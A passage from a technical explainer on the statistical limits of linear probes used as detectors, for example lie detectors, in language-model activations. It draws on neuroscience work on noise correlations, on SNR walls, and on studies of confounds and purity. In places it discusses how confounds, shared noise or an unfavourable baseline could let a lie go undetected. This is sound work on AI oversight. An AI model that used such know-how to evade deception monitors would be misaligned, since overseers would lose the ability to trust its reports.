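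A researcher can make the noise as small as they like by choosing similar texts, such as Hai and Li's matched sentences. Such pairs are useful for finding a direction but of little use for estimating the noise in practice. Hai and Li's results on more realistic text do not isolate the effect of changing the negative cases, because the positive cases changed too. Anyone who reports a d′ for a lie detector should therefore describe the honest answers used.

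### When a nuisance raises the ratio

A confound is a nuisance that is more common in one class than in the other. The nuisances so far, including the one that overlapped with the signal in the formula for a tilted direction, were equally common in both. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, uses two simple scores to show why good performance cannot rule out a confound. Let T be 1 if a text has the target property and 0 if it does not, and define N the same way for a nuisance. The first score is T, and the second is T + αN, with α between 0 and 1.

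If α is 0.8, the second score is 1 or 1.8 for positive cases and 0 or 0.8 for negative ones. Every positive scores above every negative, so both scores have an AUROC of 1, even though the second changes when only the nuisance changes.

Adding some other noise, with standard deviation σ, shows what happens to d′. Let ρ be the share of positive cases that have the nuisance, and suppose the same share of negative cases lack it. The nuisance then adds α(2ρ − 1) to the difference between the class means and α²ρ(1 − ρ) to the variance within each class, so the second score has

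d′ = (1 + α(2ρ − 1)) / √(σ² + α²ρ(1 − ρ)).

With σ = 0.5 and α = 0.8, the two scores compare as follows.

| Share of positives with the nuisance, ρ | d′ of T | d′ of T + 0.8N |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.56 |
| 0.7 | 2.00 | 2.13 |
| 0.9 | 2.00 | 2.96 |
| 0.1 | 2.00 | 0.65 |

The second score responds to the nuisance equally strongly in every row. When the nuisance is unrelated to the property, it is noise and lowers d′ from 2 to 1.56. When it accompanies the property 90% of the time, it is a confound, and d′ rises to 2.96 because the score is partly measuring the nuisance. If the correlation then reverses, d′ drops to 0.65.

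Researchers are likely to notice noise because it makes a probe test badly, but a confound makes the probe look good. If a nuisance correlates with the property at ρ = 0.9 in the training data, the probe will tend to give the nuisance a positive weight. Its d′ will also be high on held-out data from the same source, because that data has the same correlation. To find the confound, researchers have to break the correlation or change the nuisance while keeping the property fixed.

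### Equally accurate probes can measure different things

Klein did both in four settings, with Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. In restaurant reviews, the target was the reviewer's opinion of the service and the nuisance was their opinion of the food. In short biographies, the target was whether the person was a surgeon or a nurse and the nuisance was gender. The other two settings used product reviews, with negative sentiment as the target. The nuisance was negation (words such as "not" and "never") in one and references to the writer (words such as "I" and "my") in the other.

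For each setting and model, Klein built 70 probes with standard methods, including the difference of averages and logistic regression, at seven depths in the network. The main results come from training data with ρ = 0.9.

The test required edits that changed only the nuisance in a text. Crowd workers had already written suitable edits for the restaurant reviews, and a language model made the others. For example, it swapped pronouns and first names in the biographies and changed "doesn't work" to "fails" in a product review. Two language models then judged the edits without being told which attribute was supposed to change. Klein kept only the edits that both accepted, which ranged from 41% for the restaurant reviews to 93% for the biographies.

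Klein calculated sensitivity by dividing the average change in score by the average gap between the two target classes, measured on data where target and nuisance were uncorrelated. For the score T + αN, this sensitivity is α. The table gives the range of sensitivities across the probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to that of the best probe.

| Target and nuisance | Best AUROC, Qwen and Gemma | Sensitivity, Qwen | Sensitivity, Gemma |
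|---|---|---|---|
| Service and food | 0.966, 0.979 | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Occupation and gender | 0.998, 0.998 | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Sentiment and negation | 0.992, 0.994 | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |
| Sentiment and first person | 0.993, 0.994 | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |

In Qwen, even the best probes' "service" scores moved more than halfway to the other class when only the reviewer's comments about the food changed. Equally accurate occupation probes differed more than fourfold in their sensitivity to gender. Placebo edits, which replaced neutral words with synonyms, had little effect.

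AUROC did not reliably predict which probes were sensitive, as its rank correlation with sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to +0.38 across settings and models. Testing the probes only on cases where target and nuisance disagreed, such as good service with bad food, was more informative. For restaurant reviews in Qwen, the AUROC of the most accurate probes fell from about 0.96 to between 0.44 and 0.69. Under the equal-variance model, this corresponds to a drop in d′ from about 2.5 to between −0.2 and 0.7.

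An additional test on online comments used toxicity as the target and mention of Muslims or LGBTQ people as the nuisance. The probes with the highest AUROC tended to score harmless comments about these groups above toxic comments that mentioned neither, so such a confound might harm people in these groups. Klein reports this test separately because the judges rejected most of its edits, but the ranking does not depend on the edits.

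The probes seem to be sensitive to negation and first-person references mainly because these features correlate with sentiment in the training data. In the original product reviews, negation is about twice as common in negative reviews as in positive ones, while first-person references are equally common in both. Yet when the two features were equally correlated with sentiment in training, the probes were more sensitive to first-person references. When Klein trained probes on data without this correlation, the average shift fell to 0.08 or less, in either direction, for the best probes in every setting except the restaurant reviews, where it still reached 0.28 in Qwen.

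Part of the remaining problem is geometric. In the restaurant reviews, the cosine between the service and food directions was between 0.65 and 0.83. If Δ_T and Δ_N are the shifts caused by the target and the nuisance, a mean-difference probe trained on uncorrelated data has a sensitivity of

(Δ_T · Δ_N) / (Δ_T · Δ_T),

which is zero only if the two shifts are at right angles. A calculation of this kind predicted the sensitivity of Klein's mean-difference probes with an average error of 0.11. Logistic regression, which can tilt away from the nuisance, was much less affected.

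After training on uncorrelated data, a food edit still changed the service score in Qwen by a median of 0.25 of the class gap, ignoring sign. The median net shift was only 0.07 because the increases and decreases mostly cancelled. Balancing the data had turned much of the confound into noise, which still makes the probe less accurate but does not systematically favour one class.

Klein tested only one nuisance at a time in each setting, and the edits may have changed more than that nuisance. Two other language models judged that between 12% and 22% of a sample of accepted negation edits had altered the opinion or a fact, or had broken the text. The restaurant-review evidence is the least exposed to this problem, because other crowd workers had labelled the edited reviews.

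### Control tasks and nuisance erasure

A probe can also succeed by memorising its training data. To test for this, Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019, in which researchers give every word an arbitrary label and train the same kind of probe to predict it. Because the labels are arbitrary, the probe can do well only by memorising which word has which label. If probes do almost as well on the control task as on the real one, their success on the real task is weak evidence about the model.

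*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* uses a related control for directions built from only 16 pairs of prompts. It draws a random direction in the same space, scores the texts along it, and repeats the analysis with those scores. This shows how strong a result could arise by chance from a small sample.

Comparing a probe with an arbitrary labelling or a random direction cannot rule out a confound. Biographies contain information about gender, and gender is correlated with occupation in the training data, so an occupation probe that relies on gender would beat both controls without memorising anything.

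Nuisance erasure deals with a known confound directly. Klein computed the average difference in activations between texts with and without the nuisance, separately within each target class. Removing these directions from the activations before training forces the probe to be at right angles to them. For one such direction v of length 1, each activation h becomes

h − (h · v)v.

With ρ = 0.9, erasure reduced the sensitivity of a logistic-regression probe in Qwen to gender from 0.22 to 0.07, and to first-person references from 0.17 to 0.07. AUROC hardly changed. Sensitivity to food sentiment fell from 0.83 to 0.34, which is still a third of the gap between good and bad service.

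Some sensitivity may remain because the erased directions are averages. If gender shifts the activations one way in a surgeon's biography and slightly differently in someone else's, removing the average shift leaves the differences. Comparing each text with an altered copy captures more of this variation. Kirti and Zylberberg did this with image classifiers by subtracting the activations for clean pictures of blood cells from those for corrupted copies. They removed up to 50 of the main directions of difference, which substantially improved accuracy on corrupted pictures, even when they estimated the directions from separate pictures.

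Erasure can also remove part of the signal. If noise were equal in all directions, erasing a nuisance direction that had a cosine of 0.83 with the target direction would reduce the best possible d′ by 44%. The actual loss for restaurant reviews was much smaller, probably because the probes could use other directions. For some pairs of properties, it is unclear what should remain after erasure. People often use negation to express negative opinions, so a sentiment probe that ignored it completely might measure sentiment less accurately.

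Klein also tried choosing among existing probes by their AUROC on cases where target and nuisance disagreed. This method needs labels for the nuisance but no edited texts. For the occupation probes in Qwen, it lowered sensitivity to gender from 0.22 to 0.13 with almost no loss of AUROC. When the candidates included the erased probes, the method always selected one of them, and sensitivity fell to 0.03.

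All these remedies except the controls require someone to identify the nuisance and find cases where only one of the nuisance and the property is present. That was easy for gender and occupation, since there are male nurses and female surgeons. For lies, the obvious candidates include role-play and obedience to instructions, but there may be others that no one has identified yet. If a nuisance accompanied every lie in a dataset and no honest answer, researchers could not estimate its direction from variation within either class, and they would have no cases of one without the other on which to test the probe.

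## Why adding neurons, tokens or samples stops helping

One noisy score may reveal little about whether a model is lying, so a detector can combine scores from every token of an answer, from several layers, or from many answers to the same question. Neuroscientists have long studied the same strategy, since an animal can combine signals from thousands of neurons. How much the extra scores help depends on how their errors are related.

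### Averaging readings that share noise

Suppose n readings, such as different neurons' impulse counts or a probe's scores at different tokens, all have the same d′ for the same property. The property shifts their average as much as it shifts a single reading, but if their noise is independent, the average has only 1/n of the variance. Its d′ is therefore √n times that of a single reading, so averaging a hundred readings that each have a d′ of 1 gives a d′ of 10.

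Now suppose each reading has variance σ² and any two have a noise correlation of r. The variance of their sum contains n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of rσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average, (σ²/n)(1 + (n − 1)r), so averaging multiplies d′ by

√(n / (1 + (n − 1)r)).

For positive r, this never exceeds 1/√r. The table shows the d′ of the average when each reading has a d′ of 1.

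| Readings, n | r = 0 | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 7.1 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 31.6 | 9.5 | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| Limit | none | 10.0 | 3.2 | 1.4 |

With r at 0.1, ten readings do as well as 5.3 independent ones, a hundred do as well as 9.2, and no number of readings does better than 10 independent ones. This limit exists because pooling averages away the noise specific to each neuron, but the noise that all neurons share stays the same size and eventually dominates (Smith and Parker, 2021, *Correlated structure of neuronal firing in macaque visual cortex limits information*).

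This limit offered an explanation for why single neurons can be about as sensitive to a stimulus as the whole trained animal, although the animal could presumably average over many of them. Zohary, Shadlen and Newsome (1994), in *Correlated neuronal discharge rate and its implications for psychophysical performance*, recorded pairs of neurons simultaneously while repeating the same stimuli, and found an average noise correlation of 0.12. Even a correlation this small limits the d′ of an average over any number of neurons to 2.9 times that of one neuron. A pool of 100 neurons reaches about 97% of the limit, so some neuroscientists concluded that larger pools would hardly improve accuracy.

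### Subtracting the shared noise

The limit applies to averaging, which may be a poor way to combine readings. *The Effect of Correlated Variability on the Accuracy of a Population Code* (Abbott and Dayan, 1999) gives the example of adding half the readings and subtracting the other half. The shared noise cancels, and dividing the result by n leaves a variance of (σ²/n)(1 − r), which is smaller than the σ²/n that independent noise would give. But if the property shifts all readings equally, the signal cancels too.

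The method works if some readings respond to the property more strongly than others. Let the d′ of individual readings have a mean of m and a variance of v. Abbott and Dayan's result is then equivalent to

s² = n·m²/(1 + (n − 1)r) + n·v/(1 − r),

where s is the d′ of the best weighted sum. The first term is the squared d′ of the plain average. The second comes from the differences between readings, and it grows in proportion to n. In the next table, r is 0.1 and the readings have an average d′ of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.3.

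| Readings, n | d′, plain average | d′, best weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 4.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 10.5 |

So the d′ of an average can level off even when more readings would still add information. Abbott and Dayan found that, with noise of this kind, information stops growing only if every neuron responds to the stimulus in the same way, which is rare. But they used simple noise models, and real noise can have other structures.

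Two readings are enough to show which correlations do damage. If their d′ values are a and b, the best weighted sum has

d′ = √((a² + b² − 2rab)/(1 − r²)).

With a = 1 and b = 0.5, this gives:

| Noise correlation, r | d′ of the best weighted sum |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.53 |
| 0 | 1.12 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 1.12 |
| 0.9 | 1.36 |

At r = 0.5, the weaker reading doesn't help distinguish noise from signal, because a fluctuation that raises the stronger reading by 1 raises the weaker one by 0.5 on average, just as the property does. At r = 0.9, the same fluctuation raises the weaker reading by 0.9 on average. This is more than the property would raise it, so the weaker reading helps distinguish the two.

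Hu, Zylberberg and Shea-Brown (2013), in *The sign rule and beyond*, prove a sign rule for any number of neurons. Noise correlations always help, compared with independent noise, if every pair's noise correlation has the opposite sign to its signal correlation. If the signs match, weak noise correlations do harm, but strong ones may help. Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki (2026), in *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise*, derive the exact gain from adding one neuron. The gain is zero only if the linear weights that predict the new neuron's noise from the other neurons' noise also predict its response to the stimulus from their responses. Otherwise, adding the neuron improves the best weighted sum.

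### Noise that imitates the signal

Weighting the readings cannot remove noise that shifts them all in the same proportions as a change in the property would. Neuroscientists call the resulting correlations information-limiting, or differential. Smith and Parker describe neurons firing together as if the stimulus had changed when it had not.

Let I stand for the linear Fisher information, s², and let I₀ be its value without this kind of noise. The other noise has covariance Σ₀. Noise along the mean difference Δ, with a standard deviation of √ε times the length of Δ, changes the covariance to

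Σ = Σ₀ + εΔΔᵀ.

The new information follows in four steps:

1. Scale every direction w so that the property shifts its score by exactly 1. The squared d′ of a direction is then 1 divided by the variance of its score.
2. Without the added noise, the best direction has a variance of 1/I₀.
3. The added noise moves each score in proportion to the shift that the property causes. All the shifts are now 1, so it adds ε to the variance of every direction.
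4. The best direction therefore stays the same, but its variance becomes 1/I₀ + ε.

Inverting that variance gives

I = I₀ / (1 + εI₀),

which never exceeds 1/ε. The earlier formula for a nuisance that overlaps completely with the signal, s/√(1 + η²), is the same result with η² = εI₀.

If ε is 0.04, the added noise has a standard deviation of one fifth of the shift, so information cannot exceed 25 and d′ cannot exceed 5. The next table assumes that each reading adds 0.1 to I₀.

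| Readings | I₀ | I | d′ without the added noise | d′ with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 7.1 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| 250 | 25 | 12.5 | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 20.0 | 10.0 | 4.5 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 24.4 | 31.6 | 4.9 |

This noise would be hard to find by comparing pairs of readings. A reading that contributes 0.1 to I₀ has a d′ of 0.32, and the added noise raises its variance by only 0.4%. If the rest of the noise were independent, the correlation between two such readings would be 0.004, one thirtieth of the average that Zohary and colleagues measured. Larger, harmless correlations could easily hide this noise.

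There is good reason to expect such noise in the brain. In *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations*, Lakshminarasimhan, Pouget and colleagues (2018) point out that cortical neurons receive their input from a smaller population. The cortex therefore inherits the noise in that input along with the signal, and adding more cortical neurons cannot average the noise away.

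Whether information is limited also affects what we can conclude from experiments on the brain. Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues analysed data from macaques judging which way they were heading. Neurons in one brain area, VIP, predicted the animals' choices better than neurons in another, MSTd, but inactivating MSTd impaired performance and inactivating VIP did not. The data were consistent with the brain giving VIP either too much weight or too little, depending on the assumed structure of the noise.

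### Recordings from the mouse visual cortex

*Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations* looked for a limit on the information carried by neurons in the primary visual cortex of mice. Four mice watched faint striped patterns drift in one of eight directions while the researchers recorded between 273 and 386 neurons at a time. As they included more neurons, each additional neuron added less information about the direction of drift. They also shuffled the trials, so that the neurons' responses came from different showings of the same pattern and no longer shared noise. With the shuffled data, information grew in proportion to the number of neurons.

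The researchers assumed that N neurons would provide cN of information without information-limiting noise, where c is the contribution of one neuron. If I∞ is the limit, the formula for I becomes

1/I = 1/(cN) + 1/I∞.

Plotting 1/I against 1/N should then give a straight line that meets the vertical axis at 1/I∞, or at zero if there is no limit. Straight lines fitted the data almost perfectly, and every intercept was significantly above zero. By this formula, reaching 95% of the limit takes 19 times as many neurons as reaching half of it. The study's estimate for 95% was tens of thousands of neurons, out of the hundreds of thousands in this part of the brain.

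The most informative neurons, about 30% of those recorded, provided 90% of the information for telling one pair of directions apart, but only about 55% for a neighbouring pair. A probe restricted to the most useful dimensions for one kind of lie could likewise miss information about another kind.

In 2021, Stringer and colleagues reported very precise coding in much larger recordings. They recorded between 17,631 and 21,469 neurons in each of five mice looking at stripes tilted by 43 to 47 degrees. Precision showed no sign of levelling off within the recorded populations, although the curve used for extrapolation implied an eventual limit.

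Moosavi and colleagues reanalysed these recordings in 2026 and concluded that the noise imposes no limit. They measured how the noise along its perpendicular axes changed as they sampled more neurons, and how much of the signal lay along each axis, rather than fitting a curve to the information itself. These measurements determine s², which is the sum of a²/λ over the axes, where a is the part of Δ along an axis and λ is the noise variance there.

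The squared length of Δ grows in proportion to the number of sampled neurons, N. If λ also grows in proportion to N along some axis, that axis's contribution is bounded. If λ grows more slowly, the contribution keeps growing unless the axis's share of the signal shrinks fast enough. The signal-to-noise ratio therefore has a limit only if the signal concentrates on the noisiest axes.

In the mouse data, the noise variance of the i-th noisiest axis fell roughly as i^−(1+α), and an axis's share of the signal was proportional to λ^γ. Moosavi and colleagues prove that with this pattern, information has a limit only if

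γ > (2 + α)/(1 + α).

For one mouse, α was 0.164 and γ was 1.415, well below the critical value of 1.859. After correction for the limited number of trials, the averages over the five mice were 0.10 for α, 1.26 for γ and 1.91 for the critical value. In every mouse, γ stayed below the critical value.

Even without a limit, additional neurons are not very useful. With the first mouse's exponents, information grows as N^0.52, so doubling d′ takes about 15 times as many neurons, compared with four times as many if the noise were independent.

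Moosavi and colleagues also argue that a good fit to a curve with a limit cannot prove that a limit exists. Two invented curves show why. In one, information grows as N^0.517 without limit, and in the other it is proportional to N/(N + 186), which has a limit. If both have the same value at 100 neurons, they differ by less than 4% at 200 and agree again at 300, but at 10,000 the unlimited curve is almost four times as high. Discarding the axes with little noise can cause a similar error. When Moosavi and colleagues applied an earlier study's dimensionality-reduction method to simulated data without a limit, the information appeared to level off.

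This weakens the case for a limit based on a few hundred neurons. But concluding that there is no limit is also an extrapolation, because it assumes that the measured patterns continue in larger populations. Moosavi and colleagues accept that the information reaching the retina and the number of neurons in the brain also set limits. The studies used different stimuli as well. In the 2021 scaling study, the number of neurons needed to reach 95% of the limit rose slowly with the limit, so even if there is a limit, the larger recordings may not have come close enough to reveal it.

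### Strong correlations and mutual information

Mahuas, Buffet and colleagues (2024) object in *Strong, but not weak, noise correlations are beneficial for population coding* that even information-limiting correlations can be beneficial. They measure mutual information, which is how much a response reduces uncertainty about which of many possible stimuli caused it. Linear Fisher information, like d′, measures only how well the response separates two given stimuli.

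One study recorded neurons in a rat's retina during three films and compared the responses with shuffled ones. Nearby neurons had positive noise correlations during all three. These correlations generally reduced mutual information in the film of a flickering chequerboard. They increased it in the film of moving discs, although the noise and signal correlations had the same sign. The noise correlations in that film were about as strong as the signal correlations, and a model of two neurons predicts that noise correlations this strong help.

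Mahuas and colleagues then simulated two neurons with information-limiting noise. Strengthening the correlations always lowered Fisher information, but mutual information rose once they were strong enough. As the stimulus changes, the neurons' average responses trace out a curve. Noise that resembles a small change in the stimulus shifts the responses along this curve. Because the curve bends, a large shift in the same direction leaves it, giving a response that no stimulus would normally produce.

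This does not raise the limit for an ordinary lie detector, which separates only two classes. If both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance, their mutual information depends only on s and on how common each class is, so noise that lowers s also lowers mutual information. The comparison is with independent noise of the same size in each neuron, so it doesn't imply that adding shared noise to existing readings would help.

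### Tokens, layers and repeated answers

The averaging formulas apply to language models too, but the correlations have different causes. Repeated runs of the same text have a correlation (r) of nearly 1, so averaging them barely improves the signal-to-noise ratio.

Sampling several answers to one prompt helps a little more. In the earlier example, the standard deviation was 0.8 between prompts and 0.6 between answers to the same prompt. Answers to the same prompt therefore share 0.64 of a total variance of 1, so r is 0.64. If the probe detects whether the prompt is a test, averaging five answers multiplies its d′ by 1.19, and averaging more can't multiply it by more than 1.25. Reducing the remaining noise requires different prompts for the same test, or a direction less sensitive to the prompt's wording.

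The limit for tokens depends on whether correlations fade with distance. Abbott and Dayan analyse noise whose correlation is c between neighbouring readings, c² between readings two places apart, c³ three places apart, and so on. A large number n of such readings is equivalent to about n(1 − c)/(1 + c) independent ones. If c is 0.9, then 1,900 tokens are equivalent to about 100 independent readings, which makes d′ 10 times as large as it is for one token. Doubling the number of tokens would still raise d′ to about 14 times its one-token value.

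All tokens in a text share its topic, style and persona. If these shared features keep the correlation between distant tokens at 0.05, averaging can multiply d′ by at most 4.5, however long the text is. Adding text on a new topic would help more than adding text on the same one.

Adding tokens can reduce d′ if the property affects only some of them. Suppose a lie shifts the scores of 10 tokens in an answer of 200, and the noise is independent across tokens. Averaging the 10 affected tokens gives 3.2 times the d′ of one affected token. Averaging all 200 gives only 0.71 times, because the other 190 add noise without any signal.

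Additional layers may add less new information than their number suggests. All layers share one residual stream, so a nuisance that affects one layer's score often affects the next one's too. Each layer is also a fixed function of the previous layer's activations at the same token and earlier ones, so it cannot contain information about the text that all of those activations lacked. A later layer can still make information that is already there easier for a linear probe to read, which is one reason lie detectors that combine layers may do better.

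As the example of two readings shows, a layer that is strongly correlated with another can still help if lying shifts it by a different amount than the shared noise does. Smith and Parker recorded from two visual areas in two macaques judging depth. Within each area, noise correlations were stronger for neurons with similar preferences, which is the harmful pattern, but between the areas they were weaker for such neurons. Smith and Parker suggest that combining signals across areas may reduce the damage. Comparing noise correlations within and between a model's layers would show whether a probe could gain in the same way.

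A linear probe normally already reads every dimension of an activation, so the closest equivalent to adding neurons is using a wider model. If the number of active features stayed the same, the extra dimensions would reduce interference, but they would not reduce noise along Δ that grows with the signal.

Such noise would arise if honesty came in degrees. For example, a model can be certain that a statement is false or merely doubt it. Suppose differences in doubt move the activations along the lying direction with a standard deviation of one fifth of the average shift between honest answers and lies. Then ε is 0.04, and no linear probe can have a d′ above 5. If the doubt affects every layer and token in proportion to the lying signal there, reading more layers or tokens would not raise this limit.

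The test for a limit in neurons also works for tokens. One computes d′ for averages over n tokens, for several values of n, then plots 1/d′² against 1/n and extends the line to 1/n = 0. With equal correlations and equal shifts, the line is exactly straight, and its intercept is r divided by the squared d′ of one token. A plot of AUROC could level off even if d′ kept growing. As with neurons, an intercept above zero is stronger evidence of a limit if the data include very long texts, because correlations that fade slowly can look constant in short texts.

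### The SNR wall

So far we have assumed that the size of the noise is known. Radio engineers have found a stricter limit for cases where it is not. In *SNR Walls for Signal Detection*, Tandra and Sahai (2008) show that small uncertainties about the noise can make a weak signal impossible to detect reliably, however long it is observed. They call the signal-to-noise ratio below which this happens the SNR wall.

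*BCI-Walls* (Porr and Muñoz Bohollo, 2022) derives the wall for a detector that measures average power, the mean of the squared voltage. Here the signal-to-noise ratio is the signal's power divided by the noise's power, not d′. Suppose the noise has a nominal power of σ², but its true power could be anywhere from σ²/ρ to ρσ².

1. If the detector averages for long enough, random fluctuations disappear and it measures the total power exactly.
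2. Without a signal, the total could be as high as ρσ², so the threshold must be at least that high to avoid false alarms.
3. With a signal of power P, the total could be as low as P + σ²/ρ.
4. The detector is sure to catch the signal only if P + σ²/ρ is greater than ρσ².

Dividing by σ² gives the condition

P/σ² > ρ − 1/ρ.

If the noise power is uncertain by a factor of 1.1, the wall is at 0.19. Porr and Muñoz Bohollo also give an approximate formula for the number of samples needed near the wall. The table shows the results for a detector with a 95% hit rate and a 1% false-alarm rate.

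| Signal power / noise power | Samples needed, noise power known exactly | Samples needed, ρ = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 350 | 2,700 |
| 0.25 | 500 | 9,000 |
| 0.20 | 790 | 380,000 |
| 0.15 | 1,400 | no number is enough |

Porr and Muñoz Bohollo used the wall to judge when a computer could detect deliberate changes in a person's brain activity through an electrode on the scalp. They recorded 20 volunteers, two of whom they excluded, during activities such as reading, clenching the jaw and playing a phone game. They calculated ρ by comparing the highest and lowest noise power in any two-second window. Muscle activity and eye movements made the changes much harder to detect. This method may underestimate what long averages can detect, because noise that rises and falls many times during one measurement partly evens out. The wall applies in full when the noise stays at one unknown level throughout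 the measurement.

A linear probe measures a shift in the mean, so an uncertain baseline matters more to it than uncertain noise power. Suppose that in some new setting, we know only that the mean score of honest text is between −δ and δ. If lying raises the mean by D, the mean score of lies could be anywhere from D − δ to D + δ. The two ranges overlap unless D is greater than 2δ, so even with unlimited data, no threshold can guarantee the detection of a smaller shift without risking false alarms.

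For example, suppose δ is 0.3 and D is 0.5, in standard deviations of a single token's score. Averaging 10,000 independent scores reduces the random error to 0.01, and the √n law predicts a d′ of 50. But an average of 0.25 could come from honest text with a baseline of 0.25 or from lies with a baseline of −0.25. Averaging more tokens from the same setting would make the estimate of 0.25 more precise, but it wouldn't show which explanation is right.

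If the baseline varies at random between settings, it acts as noise shared by all tokens in a setting. A baseline spread evenly between −0.3 and 0.3 has a standard deviation of 0.17, so d′ across many settings approaches 0.5/0.17, or 2.9. The detector would then work fairly well on average but could still fail completely in settings with an unfavourable baseline. This matters most if someone can choose the setting to hide a lie.

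Knowing the baseline more precisely makes smaller shifts detectable. A hundred independent scores on known-honest text from the same setting would determine the baseline to within about 0.2 (two standard errors). The largest shift that could stay hidden would then fall from 0.6 to 0.4, below the shift of 0.5 that lying causes.

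## Limits on detection and how to tell them apart

Noise that averaging cannot remove is only one possible cause of a weak probe result. Each row of this table describes a different problem that would by itself produce an AUROC of about 0.75.

| Problem | Example |
|---|---|
| Weak separation | s is 0.95 |
| Evidence in only some texts | s is 8, but only 30% of texts carry evidence |
| Curved representation | The classes lie on a sphere whose radius is 0.48 standard deviations of the noise |
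| Errors in the test labels | The detector is perfect, but 25% of the labels are wrong |
| Too few training examples | s is 4, but the probe learns 4,096 dimensions from 62 examples |
| Wrong direction | s is 4, but the probe's direction is 76 degrees from the best one after whitening |

Someone who knew only the AUROC could not tell whether to collect more data, correct the labels or give up on the probe. (A nuisance that overlaps with the signal and noise that all readings share both reduce s, so they belong to the first row.)

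### Evidence in only some of the texts

In Hai and Li's theory of social-bias probes, a share α of the texts in each class, which they call the purity, carries evidence in the form of a demographic marker such as "man" or "woman". The texts with evidence form two normally distributed clusters with separation s. The other texts have the same covariance and a mean midway between the clusters, whatever their label. We find the best possible AUROC by comparing a random positive case with a random negative one.

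1. With probability α², both carry evidence. Their mean scores are s apart, so the positive case scores higher with probability Φ(s/√2).
2. With probability 2α(1 − α), only one carries evidence. The mean scores are s/2 apart, and the probability is Φ(s/(2√2)).
3. With probability (1 − α)², neither carries evidence, and the probability is 1/2.

Adding these up gives the purity law:

AUROC = α²Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α)Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2.

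| Purity, α | AUROC, s = 2 | AUROC, s = 4 | AUROC, s = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.551 | 0.581 | 0.595 |
| 0.3 | 0.647 | 0.722 | 0.754 |
| 0.5 | 0.735 | 0.835 | 0.874 |
| 1 | 0.921 | 0.998 | 1.000 |

With s at 8 and α at 0.3, an infinite separation would add only 0.001 to the AUROC, while raising α to 0.5 would add 0.12. A researcher could raise α by scoring only the passages likely to contain evidence, such as the disputed claim in a long answer.

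A more complex probe would not help. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best detector at any false-alarm rate is one that raises an alarm when the likelihood ratio is high enough. This is how probable an activation is for a positive case, divided by how probable it is for a negative one. Let v = ΔᵀΣ⁻¹(h − m), where h is the activation and m is the midpoint between the clusters. Hai and Li show that

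likelihood ratio = (α·e^(v/2 − s²/8) + 1 − α) / (α·e^(−v/2 − s²/8) + 1 − α).

As v rises, the numerator of the likelihood ratio grows and the denominator shrinks, so ranking cases by the ratio gives the same order as ranking them by v, a linear score.

Hai and Li tested the law on Google's BERT, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and four sizes of OpenAI's GPT-2. For each of four attributes (gender, race, religion and age), they wrote 680 sentences with a marker of that attribute and 680 that used a neutral word such as "person" instead, in the same contexts. They gave the neutral sentences random labels and mixed the two sets in various proportions.

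When every sentence had a marker, the AUROC was 1.000 for all 24 combinations of model and attribute, although the estimates of s ranged from 8 to 40. When 30% of sentences had a marker, the AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.73, slightly below the predicted 0.75. Over nine values of α, the average error of the prediction was 0.015 for the median combination and 0.048 for the worst. In 35 synthetic settings, where Hai and Li knew s and the best direction, the largest error was 0.006.

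The results from real models are a weaker test of the law than they may seem, because at such large separations it depends almost entirely on α, which Hai and Li set themselves. When they instead fitted s to each curve, the best value was between 3 and 8 for 22 of the 24 combinations, far below the measured separations. A likely reason is that probes trained on 300 sentences or fewer do not find the best direction.

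Neither of the two nonlinear probes tested, a kernel support vector machine and a small neural network, beat the purity law on synthetic data. Over 72 settings with real activations, AUROC was typically 0.068 lower for the support vector machine than for the linear probe, and 0.015 lower for the neural network. The neural network beat the linear probe by more than 0.005 in only four settings. With so few examples, the nonlinear probes lost more by fitting chance patterns than they gained from their flexibility.

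### Curved representations

A linear probe depends on the straight-line distance between classes. If a model represents a property along a curved surface, the classes can be far apart along the surface but much closer in a straight line. On a sphere of radius R, two points at a distance r along the surface are 2R·sin(r/(2R)) apart in a straight line, which is never more than 2R. If the noise along that line has standard deviation σ, then approximately

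d′ = (2R/σ)·sin(r/(2R)) ≤ 2R/σ.

Hai and Li write this in terms of the curvature κ = 1/R². The AUROC cannot exceed Φ(√2/(σ√κ)), which is 0.921 when R equals σ, however far apart the classes are along the surface.

A nonlinear probe could in principle measure distance along the surface, but whether this helps depends on the noise. Activations' positions on the surface remain readable if the noise moves them only along it, but are blurred if the noise moves them in every direction. Hai and Li simulated the second case, and neither nonlinear probe beat the linear one. Even a detector that used the true shape of the sphere had an AUROC of 0.934 in one setting, compared with 0.933 for the linear probe. They did not calculate the ceiling for any language model, because they knew σ only in the simulations. So curvature might limit real probes, but they have not shown that it does.

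Nonlinear probes have much more to gain when Δ is zero but the classes differ in some other way.

### The smallest purity an audit can detect

On a test set of n cases, half of them positive, a useless probe's AUROC varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 1/√(3n), or 0.033 for 300 cases. Limiting the risk of mistaking chance for a signal to 5% requires a threshold 1.64 standard deviations above 0.5. To exceed that threshold 80% of the time, a probe needs a true AUROC another 0.84 standard deviations higher, or 0.583 for 300 cases.

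For small s and α, the purity law simplifies to AUROC − 0.5 ≈ αs/(2√π). Setting this equal to the required 2.49/√(3n) gives the smallest detectable purity:

α* ≈ 2.05 × 2.49/(s√n).

For s = 1 and n = 300, α* is about 0.3. If fewer than 30% of the texts carry evidence, a result near chance may mean only that the audit was too small. Detecting a purity of 0.1 would take about 2,600 test cases. Increasing s lowers α*, but with 300 cases α* does not fall below about 0.09, however large s becomes.

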